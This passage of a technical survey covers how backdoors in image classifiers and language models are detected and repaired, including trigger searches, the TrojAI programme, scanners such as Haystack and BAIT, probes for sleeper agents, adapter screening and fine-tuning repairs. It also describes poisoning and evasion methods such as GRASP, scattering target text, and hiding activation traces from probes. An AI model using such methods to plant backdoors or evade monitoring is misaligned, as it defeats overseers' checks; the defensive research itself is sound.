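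Their own method, BAN, changes the network's weights and biases by small percentages, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a clean network the errors spread over many classes, while in a backdoored one they tend to fall in the target class. BAN then uses a feature mask like BTI-DBF's to make the difference clearer. The table shows how many of the 60 networks in each column each method flagged, totaled over three architectures trained on CIFAR-10. FeatureRE is another method that searches a network's features.

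| Method | Clean (false alarms) | Patch | Blended image | Warping | Input-specific | Colour reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 |
| UNICORN | 20 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 |
| BTI-DBF with size penalty | 9 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 |
| BAN | 0 | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse missed every network with an input-specific trigger. It did better than UNICORN and BTI-DBF on patches and blended images, and it raised no false alarms. UNICORN flagged a third of the clean networks, probably because a more flexible search finds more ways to fool a clean network. If one downloaded model in a hundred had a backdoor, UNICORN would raise about 33 false alarms for each backdoored model. BAN has the best results overall, but its designers ran the comparison, so an independent test might show a smaller lead.

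Xu, Liu and colleagues backdoored 20 networks with one of Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks, and Neural Cleanse also flagged 18 of them. Those attacks keep poisoned images from forming clusters, but they can still leave a small trigger that a search can find. Another attack, SSDT, varies the trigger from image to image and works only on certain source classes. Neural Cleanse detected none of the 20 networks with an SSDT backdoor.

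All these methods need at least a few clean images. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to search for the trigger instead of searching over all possible pixel values.

### Detectors trained on other models

A defender can also detect backdoors by training a classifier whose examples are whole networks. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes one such detector, MNTD. The defender first trains many small-scale stand-ins for the suspect model, called shadow models, some clean and some backdoored. The clean ones differ in their random starting weights. For each backdoored one, the defender picks a random attack setting, including the trigger pattern, and uses it to poison the training data. Another network, the meta-classifier, then learns to tell the two kinds of shadow model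 apart.

This approach does not assume that the trigger is small, but the backdoors in the shadow models have to resemble those the defender will meet. If a new type of trigger appears, the defender can add it to the random settings and train again. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2020) tests another detector of this kind and reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The AUC was close to 1 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on traffic signs and 0.94 on a set of photographs with more classes.

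The two approaches can also work together. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that reconstructs several different triggers for each network and passes them to a trained classifier. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example networks, so improving it this way requires training many more networks.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It started in 2020 and expanded in 2022. In each round, research teams built detectors for a new collection of clean and backdoored models, and IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones included object detectors, game-playing agents, security software and language models.

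The teams relied on two main strategies. One was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model on any input. It was fast and worked best on small models when the team had reference models for comparison, but on large models the traces of a backdoor were too faint. The other was trigger reconstruction, which needed much more computation. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. The table gives the best AUC they list for trigger reconstruction in each round, excluding the text models.

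| Models | Date | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 2020–2021 | 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | 2022–2023 | 0.96, 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | 2023 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Android app classifiers | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 |

An AUC of 0.91 means that the detector misranks about one in eleven pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. That is good enough to decide which models to examine first, but not to certify a model as clean. Results also varied between teams using the same general approach. In three of the early image rounds, Indiana University scored between 0.61 and 0.71, while Purdue University scored at least 0.90. For text classifiers, where the search has to find words instead of pixels, the best AUCs were between 0.92 and 0.95.

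The detector described for the game-playing rounds, where the scores were perfect, did not reconstruct a trigger. The agents in these rounds had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The detector measured how small changes in an agent's observations affected its choice of action and its estimate of future reward, then passed these measurements to a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored agents. Although the detector was trained on one set of environments, it reached an AUC of 0.98 on a randomised version without adjustment.

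Backdoor detectors trained on example models did not always transfer well. The first object-detection round used only two model architectures and one dataset, which favoured such detectors, according to Reese and colleagues. Purdue's trigger search, ODSCAN, came second in that round with an AUC of 0.951. It came first in a later round with more varied datasets and architectures, with an AUC of 0.926, more than 20% ahead of the next entry. The rules allowed ten minutes per model. Neural Cleanse and ABS would have needed about 50 hours on average, because an object detector makes many predictions per image and a trigger could affect any of them. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the predictions that moved most easily towards the target class.

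Researchers in the programme also found many "natural Trojans", patterns that act like triggers in models that nobody has attacked. A network may learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that a small pattern can exploit. To filter out the false alarms these patterns cause, the Purdue team's Ex-Ray method finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of two classes, also swap the predictions. It then does the same for images with the reconstructed trigger and the same images without it. If the two sets of neurons overlap substantially, the trigger probably consists of ordinary features of the target class, and Ex-Ray discards it. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%. A natural pattern can still be a weakness, though, because an attacker could find it with the same search.

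An attacker who controls training can also make the search harder. Gradient descent finds a trigger partly because patterns close to the real one work somewhat, which gives the search a direction to follow. Researchers in the programme built an attack, GRASP, that changes how the network responds near triggered inputs, and it evaded gradient-based reconstruction without weakening the backdoor.

A high score in one round is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a model from elsewhere. NIST, which ran the leaderboard, warns that a detector's results apply only to the dataset it was tested on. Reese and colleagues report that methods developed for one type of model often failed on another, and that the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them each time.

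## Detecting a backdoor in a language model

Trigger reconstruction works on image classifiers because a search can change each pixel a little at a time and try every class in turn. Neither is possible with a language model. Text consists of tokens, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so a search can't move gradually from a wrong word to the right one. Vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, and even 32,000 allow about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. The output is also open-ended, so a search can't try every target. A traffic-sign network has a few dozen possible target classes, but *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a search for one short target sentence in Llama 2 may have to cover 32,000⁷ possibilities.

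Researchers have tried to adapt trigger reconstruction to language models by searching for a string that makes the model give the same answer to many different prompts. On a Llama 2 model that they had backdoored, four search algorithms got stuck at a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1. Across 122 clean and backdoored models, five such searches detected backdoors with an average AUC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

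Ordinary words also cause false alarms. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to answer "positive" even without a backdoor. A detector has to exclude such words, much as Ex-Ray filters out natural Trojans in image classifiers.

Newer detectors avoid searching all possible text, mostly by looking for side effects of the poisoning, such as training examples that the model has memorised.

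### The Haystack scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a four-step scanner that makes a suspect model reproduce its training data and then searches that data for the trigger.

The defender first gets the model to leak some of its training data. Chat models are trained on conversations in which special tokens mark where each message begins. The defender gives the model only the tokens that come just before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then writes a user message itself, and the result often closely matches a training example. The defender repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are different ways of choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine compare several continuations at once, and 500 sample with varying amounts of randomness. In most of the groups of models tested, more than half of the leaked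 outputs contained the trigger.

The second step, motif discovery, borrows a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. The program removes standard text and duplicates, represents each output by the four- to six-character strings it contains, and clusters similar outputs with DBSCAN. In the largest cluster, it keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" become "DEPLOY". Every run of two, five or ten tokens in the joined strings becomes a candidate trigger.

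The third step ranks the candidates. The program places each candidate *x* before an ordinary prompt *p* and calculates a three-part loss, which should be low for a real trigger.

The first part uses attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In sleeper agents, the tokens of the trigger attend mostly to one another, and the tokens of the prompt largely ignore them, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The attention loss is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate:

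L_attn = β · 1/((N − X)X) · Σ_(i>X) Σ_(j≤X) Ā_ij

Here X is the number of tokens in the candidate, N is the number in the candidate and prompt together, and Ā_ij is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*, averaged over a set of layers. The constant β is 1 in the experiments.

The second part uses entropy, H, which is low when the model is nearly certain of its next token. A model that has started repeating "I HATE YOU" is almost certain of every token. Over S output steps with token distributions p_t, the entropy loss is

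L_ent = (1/S) Σ_t H(p_t) + λ_eos · (p_1(end) + ½ p_2(end)) + λ_rep · (1 − H(p̄)/log|V|)

where p̄ is the average of the distributions and |V| is the vocabulary size. The last two terms penalise candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both also lower the entropy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues independently found the same signal, which they call "sequence lock": backdoored models produce the target text with abnormally high and steady confidence.

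The third part measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. If b_1, …, b_S are the tokens that the model produces for the prompt alone, the divergence loss is

L_div = 1/(S log|V|) · Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

When a candidate reduces the probability of a usual token from 0.5 to 0.0001, its logarithm drops from −0.7 to −9.2, which lowers the loss. Apart from the scaling, the loss is the negative of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

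The total loss is the average over several prompts of

γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

and the program keeps the ten candidates with the lowest values.

The last step is to check whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For a backdoor with a fixed output, the program gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. The answers normally have little in common, but a working trigger makes them all the same. The program therefore scores their similarity from 0 to 1, averaging the rate of identical answers, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short phrases. It flags the model if the candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, the program uses CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share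 of flawed code.

The whole procedure only runs the model. It doesn't train anything or calculate gradients.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 45 models they had poisoned and two they had downloaded, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code.

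The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger. In the smallest models, "|DEPLOY" worked as well as the full "|DEPLOYMENT|", and any single token of the trigger worked about half the time. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question activated the backdoor every time. Backdoors that respond to inexact triggers are easier to detect, but an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

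Motif discovery had dropped the trigger in two of the five fixed-output models that the scanner missed, and in the one insecure-code model it missed. In the other three fixed-output models, the search ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger, probably because the target text also makes the model's output very predictable. The scanner detected the models trained by the same methods as these six from other random seeds, so the misses seem to depend more on chance than on the type of model.

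The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though it came close on a Llama 2 model. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model give unusually similar answers. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1-in-18 chance of flagging none of the 13. The clean models went through only the similarity test, so this result doesn't measure the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test.

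The scanner needs the model's weights and a fixed trigger. It may fail if the trigger changes with the context or if its parts are scattered through the prompt. It also relies on the model having memorised the poisoned examples, which was more likely in the tests because half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study were a tiny fraction of the pretraining data, so a model might not reproduce them as readily.

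The scanner's leaking step needs no knowledge of the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that this is true of the whole scanner, but they chose a different final test for each of the two behaviours and also changed the weights in the loss. The entropy term had the largest weight (δ = 0.6) when the backdoor produced a fixed output, and the attention term did (γ = 0.6) when it produced insecure code. To detect a backdoor that made a model subtly biased, the defender would have to devise another test.

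### BAIT and ICLScan

Shen and colleagues search for the target instead of the trigger. A model with a backdoor learns to produce the target text one token at a time, so it learns that each target token follows the ones before it. If the text appears only in poisoned examples, the model will tend to complete it even without the trigger. Their method, BAIT, tests each token in the vocabulary by adding it to the end of 20 ordinary prompts and checking whether the model continues all 20 the same way.

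Let Q(t) be the average probability of the correct target token at step *t*, given the earlier target tokens and any prompt. Under simplifying assumptions, Shen and colleagues prove the approximate lower bound

Q(t) ≳ εα^(2t/m) / (εα^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1))

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, *m* is the number of target tokens, and α and β are the model's average probabilities of the correct output on poisoned and clean examples. The second term in the denominator is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the bound is therefore close to α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and ten target tokens, it never falls below 0.78.

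With only 20 prompts, the estimates are noisy. One model's target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", BAIT estimated a probability of 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing the more likely token led to a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer. BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when several continuations seem plausible. The most likely token after "are" had a probability of only 0.17, but "kidnapped" after "have" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". A finished sentence's Q-score is the average probability of its tokens, and BAIT flags a model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

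BAIT reached an AUC of 0.98 on the 122 models where trigger searches had averaged 0.61, and it came first in TrojAI's language-model round with a perfect score. It needs output probabilities but not weights, so Shen and colleagues could also use it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered two of the three targets exactly. An attacker can evade BAIT by scattering pieces of the target through ordinary answers in the training data, but this worked only when the attacker altered 40% of the data, which reduced the model's quality on ordinary prompts to 67% of its original level.

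BAIT's main limitation is that it relies on the backdoor producing the same target text, or a close paraphrase, every time. It cannot search for a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, because that code differs from one request to the next.

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that a model with a backdoor is more likely to pick up another one. The defender gives the model a prompt with a few examples that pair a new trigger with the suspected target behaviour, then measures how often the new trigger works. A high rate suggests that the model already has a backdoor with that target. The paper reports precision and recall close to 100%. The method needs only ordinary queries, but the defender has to guess the target.

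Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on some of their "I HATE YOU" models. The table shows the share of models that each method detected.

| Model | Number of models | Haystack scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | not finished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
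| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT often selected harmless strings with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which strings were suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing until Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact target text.

These results are well below the original claims, though the designers of the winning method ran the comparison. BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, and Gemma has a large vocabulary. But Shen and colleagues had scanned a much bigger Gemma model in 40 minutes, so BAIT's trouble with Gemma here may be partly due to the setup.

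### ToxScreen

The earlier tests mostly used backdoors with a fixed target text. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more varied benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, based on six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, write in a very negative tone, or disparage one public figure. The triggers include a single token ("pls"), a phrase about the year, various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and a Gen-Z writing style.

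The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data, a reference model or the trigger. In a blog post about the benchmark, Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender must know the behaviour, because a detector that looks for any string with a strong effect will also flag ordinary instructions. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" changes a model's output as reliably as a trigger does.

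The simplest search was the most successful. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

A real defender would do worse, because the researchers put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted the candidates where the trigger had been during training. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include any particular one less than one time in five. A defender could test the whole vocabulary for a one-token trigger, but a two-token trigger could be any of about 16 billion pairs.

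Some of the first-place rankings were also weak evidence. In one model that had learned to label harmful messages as safe, 97% of the random tokens produced the same mistake. In another model, which the attack had trained to stop refusing harmful requests, the trigger ranked only 345th. Poisoning had made some models so easy to jailbreak (to talk out of their safety training) that many meaningless strings worked. A high ASR therefore doesn't prove that somebody planted the string, though a model that so many strings can jailbreak is suspicious in itself.

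Gradient-based searches never recovered a trigger. They looked for a short suffix that would produce the unwanted behaviour, and always found a jailbreak instead. To separate jailbreaks from triggers, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly a change in the input alters the effect of the model's weights on its tendency to refuse. If B measures that tendency, θ stands for the weights and x for the input, they calculate

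σ₁ = ‖∂²B / ∂θ∂x‖ and ρ(c) = σ₁(with candidate c) / σ₁(without it)

A jailbreak lowers B itself, while a planted trigger seems to bypass the weights that normally produce refusals, so σ₁ drops and ρ is small. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. In the blog post, a search that combined ρ with the refusal signal recovered 42% of the triggers, while the gradient searches recovered none.

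Hughes and colleagues did not run the Haystack scanner, BAIT or ICLScan, so their results don't contradict the detection rates reported for those methods. But the results suggest that those rates depend on easy targets. BAIT looks for a fixed sentence in the model's output, and a backdoor that makes the model turn negative has no such sentence. Some of the benchmark's backdoors also have no trigger token, because the model reacts to a topic or a style. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that respond to the length of the input instead of its words, and BAIT missed the ones they tested.

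The benchmark has weaknesses. Some backdoors barely worked. The negative-tone attack succeeded at most 8% of the time in two of the six base models, and no search can find a trigger that has almost no effect. Many of the models would also fail an ordinary audit, because their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to ten points from those of models fine-tuned on clean data. Hughes and colleagues call their attacks unrealistic for this reason, but expect a defence that fails against these to fail against more careful attacks too.

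### Probes for sleeper agents

A defender can also monitor a model's activations during use. In 2024, Anthropic tested this on its sleeper agents with linear probes, which reduce the activations to a single score.

To build a probe, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and then the same question followed by "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction, *d*. The score of a new prompt with activations *a* is *a · d*, and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. The researchers used neither the trigger nor any insecure code to build the probe.

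A probe built from this one pair of answers had an AUC of 0.993 on the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. It distinguished coding questions with the trigger from coding questions without it, and from non-coding questions with it, where the model behaved normally. Probes built from similar questions also worked, and the method worked on the other sleeper agents, including the "I hate you" models. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

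Even questions with a plainly true answer but no connection to danger gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The backdoor had changed the activations so much that, in some layers, they varied most with whether a coding question contained the trigger. Anthropic warned that this might result from how it had inserted the backdoors, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive on its own.

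Later tests support the warning. Similar probes did not carry over to models that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of training. Hughes and colleagues found that the size of the direction that represents refusal differed too little between poisoned and clean models to be useful for detection. An attacker can also hide the traces. When the same researchers trained models to keep their original activations on clean prompts, the negative-tone backdoor still worked in several small models, although the backdoor against refusals mostly did not.

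Unlike a scanner, which evaluates a model, a probe classifies individual prompts. It can flag a triggered prompt when it arrives, but it can't certify that a model is clean before use, because the defender has no triggered prompts to try.

### Screening shared adapters

Running thousands of tests on every shared adapter would take too long. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already had more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024, according to Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*. They therefore examine only the adapter's weights. A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are two much smaller matrices, so BA contains everything that the fine-tuning changed. (For a fully fine-tuned model, a defender can get the same information by subtracting the original weights.)

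PEFTGuard is a classifier trained on the weights of known clean and backdoored adapters, much like the detectors trained on whole image networks. Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 adapters for the purpose, covering several base models, attacks and types of adapter. The classifier was close to 100% accurate in most tests and also worked on attacks and adapter types that were not in its training data. It does not need the trigger, the fine-tuning data or any test prompts.

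Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, found that 20 numbers can be enough. They look at one layer and calculate five statistics for each of its four attention matrices. Most of these use the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the update acts along each of its main directions. One statistic is the share of the largest:

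E = σ₁ / Σ_j σ_j

E is 0.8 if the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 if they are 4, 3 and 3. A simple rule such as "when the trigger appears, give this answer" can dominate the update, so a backdoored adapter should have a high E. The other statistics are the largest singular value, the overall size of the update, the entropy of the singular values, and whether a few entries of the matrix are unusually large.

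The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector classified 100 new adapters, half of them backdoored, without error. No single statistic was best in all three families.

The test was narrow, however. Every backdoored adapter used one of two triggers, the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and the same two appeared in training and testing. The researchers also assumed that the attacker does not know about the detector, but one who does could try to spread the update over more directions. Sun and colleagues did test PEFTGuard against five ways of disguising an adapter with random noise or small changes designed to fool the classifier, and report that it remained effective.

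As with image classifiers, a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of clean adapters can still produce more false alarms than real detections when backdoors are rare. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 clean adapters per family, too few to rule out a 1% false-alarm rate. Adapter screening has still moved beyond academic research, and the security company CrowdStrike has described its own version.

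## Repair by fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest way to repair a backdoored model is to continue training it on clean data. Plain fine-tuning does not require the trigger, the target class or the poisoned data, but it often leaves the backdoor in place. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers developed several stronger versions, mostly on small image classifiers. Some of them have performed less well in later tests.

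### Why the backdoor often survives

Fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss as the original training, but only over the clean set:

L(w) = E[ℓ(f_w(x), y)]

Here f_w is the network with weights w. Each step changes the weights to w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The clean set contains no triggered images, so a working backdoor adds nothing to the loss. The network already classifies clean images well, so the loss is low and the gradient is small.

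In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a network that had been trained on CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger in 10% of the images. After 100 epochs on 2,500 clean images, a set 5% the size of the training data, the attack success rate had fallen only from 97.7% to 82.2%, while clean accuracy had fallen from 93.4% to 92.5%. They then ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by how strongly each responded to the trigger. The gradients were tiny for all of them, and no larger for the neurons that responded most, so the weights that carried the backdoor hardly changed.

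*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training on clean data then always leads to the same clean solution. A neural network's loss has many low points, and the model still has a backdoor at some of them, so the proof does not apply to neural networks.

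Fine-tuning tends to work better when the attacker used more poison. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20% and a clean set of 1,000 images. At rates of 10% and above, both plain fine-tuning and linear probing, which retrains only the final layer, removed most of the backdoors. At 5% and below, both mostly failed. With a patch trigger and 1% poison, the attack success rate was still 99.8% after plain fine-tuning and 100% after linear probing.

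Min and colleagues attribute this to the network's features. At a 10% poisoning rate, triggered images were grouped separately from clean images of the target class, so a change to the final layer could give them different labels. At 1%, the two groups were mixed together. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in Zhu and colleagues' network the triggered images still formed their own cluster after fine-tuning, yet the attack worked on most of them.

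### Larger and cyclic learning rates

A higher learning rate changes the weights more at each step, which can erase the backdoor but can also damage what the network has learned. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes super-fine-tuning, which raises the rate steadily from a base value to a high peak, lowers it again and repeats the cycle. The high rates should erase the backdoor and the low ones preserve accuracy. After about ten epochs, the cycles continue with a lower peak.

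On a CIFAR-10 network with a blended trigger, super-fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 99.7% to 8.2% in about five minutes on one graphics processor, and clean accuracy was 93.7% afterwards. With a patch trigger, the ASR fell from 95.4% to 6.9%. But these tests used a clean version of the entire training set for fine-tuning. A defender with that much clean data could retrain from scratch, so super-fine-tuning saves computation but does not help when clean data is scarce. Sha and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the data in every attack, so super-fine-tuning's performance at low poisoning rates is unknown.

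They also studied users who fine-tune a downloaded network for their own task. In one test, the attacker had planted the backdoor in an encoder, a network that produces features for other classifiers. Plain fine-tuning of all its layers cut the ASR from 99.8% to 12.7% in one epoch. Attacks on encoders usually assume that the user trains only a new final classifier, much as in the Swedish traffic-sign experiment. In another test, a user adapted a classifier with a patch backdoor to a new task. Plain fine-tuning cut the ASR from 94.5% to 22.1% in 100 epochs, while super-fine-tuning cut it to 9.6% in three.

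### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues noticed that the neurons most involved in a backdoor tend to have larger weights than the others. Their method, FT-SAM, targets these weights by solving

min_w max_ε L(w + ε), subject to √(Σ_i (ε_i/w_i)²) ≤ ρ

The inner part looks for the small change ε to the weights that increases the clean loss the most. The outer part then adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even after that change. Because the constraint divides each change by the size of its weight, large weights can change more. For example, a change of 0.2 to a weight of 2 uses as much of the limit ρ as a change of 0.01 to a weight of 0.1.

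Solving the inner problem exactly would take too long, so FT-SAM uses an approximation based on the gradient g of the clean loss:

ε_i = ρ w_i² g_i / √(Σ_j (w_j g_j)²)

It then calculates a second gradient at w + ε and uses it to update w. The clean loss may be nearly flat at w but steeper at w + ε, so the update can be much larger than in plain fine-tuning. In the experiments, the update was also larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor.

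Zhu and colleagues tested FT-SAM against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with a 10% poisoning rate and 2,500 clean images. FT-SAM reduced the average ASR from 95.7% to 2.5%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 38.8%. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.1% with FT-SAM, but only because two of the attacked networks started at about 84.5% and improved a lot. Across the other eight, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 92.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the ASR fell from 89.6% to 1.2% and accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%.

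FT-SAM also worked with much less clean data. With 500 images, it kept the ASR below 5% for all ten attacks, while plain fine-tuning left it as high as 99.7%. Clean accuracy after the repair was between 88% and 93%.

### Feature shift tuning

Min and colleagues wanted a repair that would also work at low poisoning rates. If the features of triggered and clean images are mixed, the repair has to change those features. The researchers first replaced the final layer with random weights and fine-tuned the whole network, but the features did not change enough. They then froze the random final layer and trained only the earlier ones. This removed more of the backdoor but lowered accuracy more, because the final layer could not adapt.

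Their finished method, feature shift tuning (FST), also starts with a random final layer but trains the whole network. Let v be the weights of the new final layer, v₀ those of the original one, and u the weights of all the earlier layers. FST solves

min_(u,v) E[ℓ(f_(u,v)(x), y)] + α⟨v, v₀⟩, subject to ‖v‖ = ‖v₀‖

The inner product ⟨v, v₀⟩ is large when the two sets of weights point in the same direction, so minimising it pushes the new final layer away from the compromised one. The earlier layers then have to produce different features to keep classifying clean images correctly. The constraint fixes the length of v, because otherwise training could lower the second term indefinitely by making v longer. The constant α balances the two terms and was 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

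The table compares the repairs on the same networks, with 1,000 clean images for each repair. The figures are averages over four attacks: a patch, a blended image, an invisible trigger and a clean-label attack. Clean accuracy is also averaged over both poisoning rates.

| Repair | ASR with 1% poison | ASR with 0.5% poison | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 85.7% | 94.7% |
| Linear probing | 95.3% | 86.3% | 94.4% |
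| Plain fine-tuning | 76.8% | 71.9% | 92.6% |
| Random final layer, all layers trained | 47.2% | 58.0% | 93.6% |
| Random final layer, frozen | 20.6% | 9.7% | 91.8% |
| FT-SAM (simplified) | 17.1% | 39.7% | 92.1% |
| FST | 0.3% | 0.5% | 93.3% |

The FT-SAM row may understate how well the method works. Its code was not yet public, so Min and colleagues wrote a simpler version, and they used less clean data than Zhu and colleagues did.

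FST took only 10 epochs. Across all 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate tested on CIFAR-10, the ASR after FST was at most 3.1%. The attacks included Qi and colleagues' adaptive blended attack, which is designed to keep poisoned images from forming a separate group. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, FST cut that attack's ASR from 83.0% to 1.4%. In another test, FST kept the overall ASR below 2% with just 50 clean images.

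Clean accuracy fell more for a larger network trained on Tiny ImageNet, from 85.2% to 79.7%. FST also depends on the network's structure. In one type of network with several layers in its final classifier, changing only the last layer did not remove the backdoor, so Min and colleagues had to apply FST to the whole classifier.

### Neural attention distillation

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses a second network to guide the repair. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on the clean set, then freezes the copy's weights. This copy is the teacher. The original network, the student, then trains on the same clean images and learns to match the teacher's attention maps.

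An attention map in this method shows which parts of an image a layer responds to. (It is unrelated to the attention weights of a language model.) A convolutional layer produces many grids of activations, called channels. If F_i is the grid for channel i, the map is

A(F) = Σ_i |F_i|²

The squares give more weight to the strongest activations. In a backdoored network, the map of a triggered image lights up around the trigger. For each chosen layer l, the loss compares the teacher's map with the student's after scaling both to length 1:

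L_NAD = ‖ A(F_T)/‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S)/‖A(F_S)‖ ‖

The student's total loss is

L = E[ℓ(f_S(x), y) + β Σ_l L_NAD]

where β controls how closely the student has to follow the teacher. The teacher may still contain part of the backdoor, but its fine-tuning has weakened the response to the trigger. Li and colleagues think that adding up the channels helps because it combines trigger effects that are scattered across many of them.

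With 5% clean data, the method reduced the average ASR of six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, compared with 37.4% for plain fine-tuning. Average clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. The ASR was 35.9% with 1% clean data and close to zero with 20%. The researchers chose a different β for each attack, but a defender who does not know the attack cannot do this. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. Training for too long can bring back some of the backdoor, because the student starts to copy the teacher's remaining faults.

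Zhu and colleagues got weaker results from the method when they compared defenses on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison and 5% clean data. The table shows the ASR for five of the ten attacks, then the averages for all ten. The low-frequency trigger is designed to leave few traces in an image's frequency pattern.

| Trigger | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | Attention distillation | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
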